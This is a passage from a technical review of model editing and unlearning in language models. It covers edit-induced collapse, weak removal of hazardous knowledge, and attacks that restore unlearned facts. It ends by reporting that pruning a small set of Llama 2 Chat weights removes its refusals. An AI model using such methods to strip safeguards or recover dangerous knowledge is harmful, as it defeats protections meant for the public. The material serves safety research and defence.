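Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

Here v* − Wk* is the gap between ROME's target output and the matrix's current output. C records which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C shrinks the components that the key shares with most other keys. The denominator is a single number that sets the size of the update.

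Multiplying Ŵ by k* shows that the formula works. The denominator cancels, the gap closes, and the result is exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by

(v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

so a key that overlaps little with C⁻¹k* hardly changes.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie was a medical researcher. In OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of the tests, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, one edit at a time, not as a practical way to update a model.

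### Single edits that cause collapse

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, ran single edits on three models, starting again from the original weights each time. Running full benchmarks after tens of thousands of edits would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME crossed that line in all three models:

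| Model | CounterFact edits that caused collapse | Share of all edits | Perplexity, before and after the worst edit | LAMBADA accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 0.35% | 68 to 179,838 | 44.6% to 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.39% | 50 to 184,391 | 61.4% to 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 0.10% | 37 to 7,751 | 68.1% to 0.1% |

Failures this rare barely affect an average, which helps explain why earlier evaluations missed them. The edits that caused them changed ordinary facts. For example, one edit that broke GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of these edits was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt.

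### A denominator close to zero

Two teams independently traced the collapses to ROME's published code, which doesn't follow ROME's formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, give the update that the code actually computes. It uses the averaged key k* in some places and the key of the bare prompt, k°, in others:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk°) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k°)

With one key throughout, the denominator is always positive and gets close to zero only if the key itself is small. With two keys, it measures how much they overlap, so it can be tiny when they differ. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured both parts of the fraction. The last two columns here divide their averages:

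| Model | Numerator, collapse and normal | Denominator, collapse and normal | Update size, collapse and normal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 168.55 and 79.91 | 0.04 and 9.60 | 4,214 and 8.3 | 506 |
| GPT-J | 140.27 and 88.69 | 0.04 and 12.78 | 3,507 and 6.9 | 505 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.57 and 16.52 | 0.01 and 2.63 | 457 and 6.3 | 73 |

In GPT-2 XL, the smaller denominator makes the update 240 times larger, and the larger numerator roughly doubles that. The combined increase is approximate because it is a ratio of averages and 0.04 is a rounded number, which alone allows anything from 450 to 580. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) separately measured a close figure, finding that such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

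The formula also explains how an edit can succeed and still ruin the model. The bare prompt's key gets exactly the intended value because its overlap with C⁻¹k* equals the denominator, so the two cancel. But if that overlap is 0.04 and an ordinary key's overlap is about 9.6, the edit moves the ordinary key's output by about 240 times the intended amount.

The two keys are normally similar. They differ when the subject is the first token of the prompt, because that token can attend only to itself, which gives it an abnormal representation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens were an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens, so first tokens have almost the same key whatever the word. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the problem subjects, the subjects' keys looked normal. Llama 2, Llama 3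 and Mistral 7B did not collapse after these edits because their tokenizers add a special token at the start of every text. All three collapsed when the team removed that token.

Using the averaged key everywhere fixes the collapse. The highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's collapse cases fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the original 68.8. But only 5% of the edits then produced the new fact in GPT-2 XL, and 31% in GPT-J, because the matrix now responds to the averaged key while a prompt that starts with the subject still produces the abnormal one. Putting random text in front of the prompt at test time raised success to 100% in both models. However, users do not normally begin a question with random text, and even with it, success on reworded prompts was only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J.

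### The full stops in Llama 2 7B

The 21 edits that broke Llama 2 7B need a different explanation, because the special token at the start of the input means the subject never comes first. The subjects in these edits end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." and "Joe Garagiola Sr.". The same edits did no harm to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues did not explain why they broke Llama 2 7B.

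The cause may be the massive activations that Llama 2 7B also has at the first full stop, although this is an inference the team did not test. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, which here is a full stop. In the bare prompt, it is the first full stop in the text, so it should have massive activations and an abnormal key. The example random prefixes in *Rebuilding ROME* also end in full stops, so with such a prefix the subject's full stop is no longer the first, and its key should be ordinary. The two keys would then differ, as they do for first tokens in GPT-2 XL.

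The edited layer also fits this explanation, since ROME edits the sixth layer and the massive activations last from the second layer to the 30th. A simple test would be to make the same edits in Llama 2 13B, which has massive activations only at the first token. If the explanation is right, the edits should not break that model.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Fixing the code doesn't make a long series of edits safe. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited GPT-J repeatedly and found two phases of damage. At first, earlier edits gradually faded and neighbouring facts began to change. Then the model suddenly lost nearly everything, and new edits stopped working. With the original ROME, this sudden loss came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on when one of the destructive facts came up.

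MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each update over several layers, made about 1,400 edits before the model broke. The edit that broke it was harmless when the researchers made it first, so with MEMIT the damage had built up over the earlier edits.

The corrected ROME kept working through many more edits. After 5,000 successive edits in GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the facts, compared with 62.4% under the original code. But neighbouring facts stayed intact in only 59.5% of cases, down from 80.6% when every edit started from a fresh model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli acknowledge that the updates kept growing and that performance on other tasks still declined.

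Other methods show the same growth. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm, a measure of overall size, of the matrices MEMIT edits in Llama 3 8B grew to more than ten times its original value. With AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to directions that should not affect existing knowledge, the norm doubled. Every edit increased the norm.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the growth as a feedback loop. In the simplest version of the update, where C drops out, the norm after edit n obeys

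‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. A larger matrix also makes the search for the next value produce a longer vector, which enlarges the matrix again. The growth is roughly exponential. At an invented rate of 0.5% per edit, for example, the matrix's norm would be multiplied by about 7 after 400 edits and by almost 150 after 1,000. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

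Their remedy is to rescale each new value vector to the average length that such vectors have in the unedited model. In Llama 3 8B this postponed collapse for all four methods they tried:

| Method | Edits before collapse | Edits before collapse, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse in the full series of 20,877 |

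After all 20,877 edits, Llama 3 8B ranked the new answer above the old one for 98% of the facts. On neighbouring facts, it ranked the true answer higher in 60.4% of cases, down from 89.8% before editing. That is only about ten points better than a wrecked model, which ranks the two answers roughly at random and so scores about 50%. MEMIT without rescaling scored 49%, long after the model had collapsed. The rescaled model therefore kept most of its general language ability but lost much of its knowledge about similar subjects.

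Two more proposals target the growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, and tests this over 20,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the matrix by a rotation instead of adding to it. Rotations don't change the norm, no matter how many edits are made, but a stable norm doesn't guarantee that the matrix stores the right facts.

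### How well the new fact takes hold

Published success rates for single edits are often around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited the chat version of Llama 2 7B on real questions it had answered wrongly, and the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%. Two methods that keep edits in extra modules pulled the average down, but ROME's success rate also fell, from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5%.

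Much of the gap comes from how researchers had tested edits. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens, and it ignores any output beyond the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success on plain questions fell from 95% to 48%. One edited model correctly named the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name twice. Some of the drop therefore comes from outputs that contain the correct fact but add bad text around it.

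After 1,000 successive edits, the editing methods had an average success rate of 9.3%. One fine-tuning method reached 40.5%, while the others averaged about 3%. But the fine-tuning method also damaged unrelated answers. Its score for leaving them intact was between 0.4% and 20%, depending on the model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models use the new fact as a fact. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the edited model then had to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On facts from CounterFact, Llama 3 8B gave the newly inserted answer to 67–77% of such negated prompts. This suggests that the edit mostly ties a name to a word, regardless of the words in between.

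The paper describes this as a complete failure of all nine methods on all four datasets. That is an overstatement, because on one dataset Llama 3 8B gave the inserted answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly, so editing may not have caused all of the errors.

Their true-or-false test is more worrying for anyone who wants to remove a fact. After editing Qwen2.5 7B, they asked it whether each edited statement was true. The correct answer was "true", but on the CounterFact statements the edited models gave that answer only 27–37% of the time across all nine methods. The same models completed the original prompts with the new answer 65–94% of the time. The old facts probably still influenced their true-or-false answers.

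### Editing where the fact isn't

An edit can work without changing the place where the model stores the original fact. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a restoration test, did not predict where edits would work. It placed many of GPT-J's facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Yet ROME's average score for inserting the new answer was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

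Meng and colleagues had argued that tracing shows where to edit a fact, because edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing found the strongest effects. They compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts and reached the opposite conclusion. Both results can be right if the middle layers are a good place to edit almost any fact, wherever the model stores it.

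Hase and colleagues also tested other edits, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. Knowing where tracing located the fact never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. That maximum came from an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure by forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject was scrambled. Tracing hardly helped with erasure, the edit closest to a safety use. The experiments covered short English prompts in two older models, so larger models might behave differently.

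They suggest this happens because the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited matrix. Some later work skips the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tries to edit models' moral judgements, applies ROME at a software package's default layer.

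### Edits as safety fixes

A developer might edit a model so that it gives a false answer to a question about making a weapon. The edit may suppress the true answer for one phrasing while the model still uses that answer in other contexts, and later edits may undo the edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli point out that destructive edits could also serve as attacks, for example if an outsider submitted a harmless-looking correction that breaks the model.

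The safeguard that takes the least compute is to calculate the size of each update before applying it, and to reject any update hundreds of times larger than usual. Every edit should also be followed by a perplexity test on ordinary text, because the standard test of side effects checks whether answers to a few unrelated questions have changed, and it can miss a collapse. When Yang and colleagues changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL, the model got a perfect score on the standard test even though its perplexity was 6,275. Another edit, about Vanderbilt University, scored zero on that test but left perplexity at its normal level of 68.

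The developer should then let the model answer freely and stop by itself, using some prompts that start with the subject and others that mention it later. The prompts should include negations, true-or-false questions and different formats. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of the facts that ROME had successfully edited in question form did not appear when the model completed a sentence instead. After an edit that set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, the model still wrote that Neumark was born in 1869.

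When a model is edited repeatedly, the earlier edits, neighbouring facts and several general skills need repeated testing. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. In a small test on Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in batches of 20 and found that success on the first batch fell sharply as they applied later batches.

A model could pass all these checks and still contain the original fact. That may be acceptable for correcting an outdated answer, but not for keeping dangerous knowledge from someone who can question the model in unexpected ways or train it further.

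## Unlearning and the search for where knowledge is stored

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities. One reason is privacy, because language models memorise personal details from their training text and the law may require a developer to remove them. Another is safety, because models also learn facts that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. Training a model to refuse questions about these facts does not remove them, and a well-chosen prompt can still get them out. The surest remedy is to delete the relevant documents and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve nearly the same result at a small fraction of the cost.

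A model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine the same training run in a world where the right answer was 1949. If unlearning has erased the fact, the final weights give no clue as to which world they came from. In symbols,

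I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. If the weights still depend on the year in any way after unlearning, the procedure has only hidden the fact. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real language model, so researchers attack unlearned models to test how much of the removed knowledge they can recover.

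### RMU and hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a test for hazardous knowledge and an early method for removing it. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without including the most sensitive details. The method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model on two kinds of text at once and minimises

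L = ‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

averaged over tokens. Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the vector for every token of hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector. The second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text as they were.

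| Model | Biology questions | Computer security questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 68.2% to 67.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed most of the measurable knowledge and reduced overall performance only slightly. The decline was concentrated in neighbouring subjects, with scores on introductory virology and computer security falling sharply.

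Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did little better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded against the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. But RMU changes only three layers, and they concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also tested RMU against fine-tuning, but didn't aim for the method to resist it, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, just before deploying the model.

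The way RMU works makes it plausible that it hides knowledge rather than removes it. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the activations in earlier layers makes them hard for later layers to use, much as massive activations drown out the content of the first token in Llama 2. The later layers may still contain all their knowledge about viruses but no longer receive the signals needed to retrieve it. If so, restoring those signals would make the knowledge accessible again.

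Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored performance after RMU by training the model on unrelated data. That data contained none of the facts RMU was meant to remove, so the model must have kept them.

Deeb and Roger ruled out reteaching in a different way. They divided independent facts into five sets of 157, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four sets and tested it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the fifth set must come from knowledge already in the weights. For RMU and two other unlearning methods, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 60%, a model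 with every fact erased would still reach 42% of that score by guessing.

They also tried the attack on a model where they knew which layers stored the facts. They taught it the birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but the facts must still have been in the model because unlearning hadn't changed the layers that stored them. Retraining on other birthdays raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%.

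When Deeb and Roger instead let unlearning change all the layers, two of their three methods seemed to erase the birthdays. Facts added in a short extra round of training may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pre-training, so tests on invented facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

RMU is still a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it as the only baseline on two larger models and reports that its new method scores lower on the hazardous questions. But RMU also achieved low scores on such questions, and a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge was erased or hidden.

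### Writing secrets into known weights

Researchers can test unlearning by examining a model's weights instead of attacking the model. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched two open models for weight vectors that each encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover by attack.

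Such a test requires researchers to find the vectors first, and if they are wrong about where a concept is stored, they will also be wrong about whether unlearning reached it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing where the facts will be stored before training the model on them.

They took 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number, and split them into six groups. Each group got its own randomly chosen 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups. The embeddings, the normalisation scales and the last two layers were off limits. The team then continued the pre-training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people:

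1. For ordinary text, the training step updates all the weights as usual.
2. For text about a person, it computes the update for all the weights but applies it only to the 5% that belong to that person's group. A mask of ones and zeros blocks the rest.
3. Afterwards, a short round of training on the last two layers teaches the model to answer questions about people.
4. The team questions the model and keeps only the people whose details it has memorised.

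Each group's mask covers 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups are for forgetting and three for keeping, so the details to be forgotten were written into 15% of those weights. With masks of 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise enough to be useful. General ability stayed close to that of the original models.

The team tested the editing method AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods, MemFlex and SimNPO. MemFlex trains only the modules where the gradients for the facts to forget and the facts to keep point in different directions. SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability, without trying to locate where the facts are stored. For comparison, the team built an "oracle" that is given the mask and changes only the weights inside it. The oracle raises the error on the facts to forget and lowers it on the facts to keep.

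The precision score works as follows. Pick one weight from the forget mask and one from outside it, both at random. The score is the probability that unlearning changed the masked weight more, or reversed more of what it had learned. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues tried several measures of change and gave each method its best result. These are the results for email addresses, where the first two columns for each model show how much of the correct answer it still produced:

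| Method | 1B: to forget | 1B: to keep | 1B: precision | 7B: to forget | 7B: to keep | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 100% | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.911 |

In the 7B model, MemFlex's answers are indistinguishable from the oracle's, even though MemFlex, unlike the oracle, changed weights without regard to where the facts were. The oracle's score is high by construction, since it can't change anything outside the mask. The score is probably below 1 because some weights inside the mask didn't change.

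SimNPO's seemingly good results came with a large drop in the 7B model's MMLU score. The drop was between 25 and 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while the oracle never lowered the score by more than 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues describe SimNPO's side effects as slight, which is fair for the 1B model's MMLU score but not for the 7B model's.

### What came back

To test whether the details were gone, the team trained each unlearned model on the personal data of a separate set of people, which it had also memorised. They then asked the model about the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten, and counted how many had a detail resurface, meaning that it leaked at least once in 200 attempts.

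The attack recovered many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after the oracle. AlphaEdit's failure is little evidence that it hid the addresses, because its 1B model still produced 63% of the answers before the attack. The difference between SimNPO and the oracle is more interesting. Boglioni and colleagues interpret it as a sign that precise changes erase knowledge, while imprecise ones only obscure it.

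Their own results for the numerical details don't entirely fit this. SimNPO and the oracle resisted the attack equally well on these details, even though SimNPO's precision was again barely above chance. For driver's licences, the two methods leaked the same people's details, which suggests that a few details are hard to remove by any method. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model, and the team can't tell whether larger models forget better or the attack was too weak.

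Besides knowing the mask, the oracle uses a different training objective from SimNPO and changes at most 15% of the eligible weights. A fair control would run the oracle's objective on a different random 15% of those weights. Without that control, the oracle's advantage could come from the objective or from changing fewer weights.

Another complication is that the details to forget and the details to keep were always of different types, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The team chose this because some methods did badly when the types matched. But a model could then pass by learning not to give out email addresses, without forgetting any particular one. Training it on other people's details would undo that kind of rule.

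The storage is also artificial. Ordinary training doesn't scatter a person's phone number over a random 5% of individual weights, so a method that looks for structure has none to find here. AlphaEdit and MemFlex select whole matrices or modules, and a random mask covers about the same share of each, so their scores of 0.500 are almost inevitable. The team also measured precision within the parts these methods were allowed to edit, and it was no better. This shows that the methods can't find these scattered weights, but not how well they would find knowledge stored through ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not have a compact location.

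### Does it help to know the place?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the control that *LACUNA* lacks and found no benefit from knowing where the knowledge is stored. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 4,000 questions about invented authors. They treated the down-projection weights that carry one neuron's output as a single unit of storage.

They first trained each model on the 90% of questions it was meant to keep. Then they taught it the other 10% while changing only a random tenth of the neurons' output weights. Finally, they made it unlearn those questions, once by changing the same tenth and once by changing a different random tenth. To compare the two, they blended each unlearned model with the original in varying proportions, plotted how much each blend forgot against how much it kept, and measured the area under the curve, where larger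 is better.

| Unlearning method | Llama: right place | Llama: wrong place | OLMo: right place | OLMo: wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and targeting the wrong place worked better in half the cases. Five repetitions are too few to show that the two procedures are equal, but any advantage of the right place must be small. In a separate test on ordinarily trained models, three published methods for finding the relevant neurons all did worse than choosing neurons at random. Hase and colleagues had found the same kind of disconnect between locating facts and editing them.

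Lee and colleagues then changed the training target from the final answers to the output of each feed-forward block. They trained the selected weights so that this output matched that of a model that had never learned the facts. The wrong tenth of the weights could do this about as well as the right tenth. They conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of weights.

*LACUNA* conflicts with Lee and colleagues' results on one point. Boglioni and colleagues say the oracle forgets the facts well and keeps the rest intact because it is given the facts' locations. Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the same objective applied to a random mask of equal size might have worked as well.

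The findings don't conflict on resurfacing, because Lee and colleagues measured what the models produced after unlearning but didn't train them further to see what would return. If the facts are in one set of weights and unlearning changes another, the changes must be cancelling the effect of the weights that store the facts. Further training could undo that cancellation, even if it was perfect in every answer before. So where unlearning changes the weights may affect how long the forgetting lasts, even if it doesn't affect how well the model appears to forget. Running the resurfacing attack on Lee and colleagues' unlearned models would test this directly.

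An earlier study, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), supports the idea that location affects durability. Causal tracing and similar methods look for components that affect the answer, which tend to be those that extract a fact and put it into words. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the feed-forward layers that first add the fact to the residual stream. For facts about athletes' sports, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

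They then edited which sport three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, associated with 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components. Retraining the models on the true sports of half these athletes restored up to 63% of the lost accuracy on the other half when causal tracing had guided the edits, but only about 20% when the edits had targeted the fact-lookup layers. The fact-lookup edits also carried over far better to multiple-choice questions. In the models edited by causal tracing, a classifier could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so those edits had mostly kept that information from reaching the output.

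This study included the comparison that *LACUNA* needed. The team also edited random components and random feed-forward layers of the same total size, and editing the fact-lookup layers still worked better. The relearning result is narrow, though, because it comes from one task with three possible sports. The other tasks couldn't show which edits worked better, because the facts came back either too easily or not at all, whichever components the team had edited.

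Lee and colleagues chose their weights at random from all layers, so both the right and wrong places were spread throughout the model. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the same computation. The stage may matter much more than the exact neurons.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

If finding knowledge after training is this hard, a developer could control where it goes during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Gradient Routing*. The method uses the same kind of mask as *LACUNA*, but for removal instead of testing. The developer labels the documents on a sensitive subject, uses the mask so that training on them updates only a reserved part of the network, and deletes that part after training.

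Labels are never complete, so the model will train on some sensitive documents as if they were ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues argue that this does limited harm because of an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part of the network can predict sensitive text, the error on an unlabelled sensitive document is already small, so the other weights have little left to learn from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to part of the network and then removed it. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as after RMU. When some documents were mislabelled, their method also removed more of the unwanted knowledge than excluding the labelled documents from training, with the same performance on other text.

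Reserving a separate part for every subject becomes impractical when someone might want any of millions of subjects removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, therefore let sources share neurons in different combinations. Each feed-forward block in their billion-weight model has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles switches on 100 neurons from the pool, picked by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 of these neurons on average.

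Training sorts facts between the shared neurons and each article's own neurons without anyone labeling them. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, so a fact that occurs in only one keeps getting overwritten there. The article's own neurons suffer much less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves little training error to push it into the shared neurons. The shared neurons do learn facts that many articles repeat. To unlearn an article, the developer stops switching on its combination of neurons.

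Ghosal and colleagues turned off the neurons for particular articles and compared the result with a model retrained without those articles. Their model lost the facts that the retrained model also lacked, and it kept those that other articles supported. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the target facts. Ghosal and colleagues' model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, and a conventional model of the same size averaged 55.5%.

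They also trained a model on web text plus the seven Harry Potter books. They then switched off the books' neurons, fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured how well it predicted the rest. It learned at nearly the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. This comparison matters because any capable model can learn from books that an attacker supplies. In a conventional model, by contrast, fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning reversed unlearning with NPO.

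Switching off a combination leaves the article's knowledge in the model, so if the weights are released, anyone who has the code and the title can work out which neurons to switch back on. The developer can permanently delete the neurons instead, but each article deleted removes 1.25% of the pool, which other articles also use. If the combinations are independent, deleting 55 articles would remove about half the pool. Permanent deletion therefore suits a few large sources better than millions of small ones. Ghosal and colleagues tested relearning with the books' neurons switched off, which matches an attacker who can fine-tune the model through a company's service but can't choose which neurons are on.

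Their method also works only for sources the developer defined before training. They haven't shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or that it holds in much larger models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The simplest way to keep a fact out of the weights is never to train on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

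The figures for these approaches are not comparable, because ten steps for NPO, a sevenfold gain over RMU and 10,000 steps for filtering come from different models, texts and definitions of recovery. Still, methods that act before or during training have held up far better than most that act afterwards. The fact-lookup edits are a partial exception, though they address a much easier problem.

Filtering leaves nothing for an attacker to switch back on, so it is the better choice for a model whose weights will be public. But the developer must know what to exclude before an expensive training run, and the model learns as usual from any documents the filter misses. With confinement, one training run can produce a full model for approved researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for RMU, with the original model available only to vetted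 users.

### Why a critical weight is a poor target

Removing a super weight would be a poor method of unlearning because it would ruin the model's answers on every subject. Setting this one number to zero in Llama-7B brought its scores on most tests close to guessing, and would probably do the same to its score on the hazardous questions. The facts about viruses would still be in the other weights, since the change would disable machinery that all the model's knowledge depends on without targeting particular facts.

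Such damage can also be easy to repair, as a short training run on OLMo-1B showed. Someone who repaired a model this way would recover the dangerous knowledge along with everything else, without needing any documents about it.

Unlearning methods that spare general ability can still leave hazardous knowledge in the model. RMU targets hazardous text far more precisely than deleting a super weight would, and it needs to change only three layers. If the rest of the model still holds the knowledge, an attacker can recover it by undoing or bypassing the change in those layers, without teaching it again. The size of the original change is therefore a poor guide to how secure it is.

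## The small set of weights behind refusal in Llama 2 Chat

Developers usually train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge instead of removing the knowledge itself. If a small, separate part of the network produced the refusals, anyone with the weights could delete that part and keep a working model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that Llama 2 Chat has such a part. The claim that safety depends on a small region of a model comes largely from this study.

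The team looked for weights that matter a lot for refusing harmful requests but little for ordinary tasks. These safety-critical weights made up about 3% of the model. When the team removed them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0 to over 90%, but it kept most of its general ability.

A weight matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, called ranks, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Llama 2 7B's matrices have up to 4,096 ranks, and removing about 2.5% of them also stopped most refusals. The 13B version behaved much like the 7B one.

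General ability here means average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The intact 7B model scored 58%, and the team treated anything above 50% as reasonable. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would average 37.5%. A model at 50% has therefore lost about two-fifths of the intact model's lead over guessing. Some removals reduced accuracy less. After one of them, accuracy stayed at 58%, and the model complied with 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use.

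The team counted an answer as compliant if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Nonsense would also pass, so the figure of over 90% may include some useless answers. Later experiments also found large increases when a second language model judged whether the answers were harmful, so the counting method alone doesn't explain the effect.

### Protecting the region

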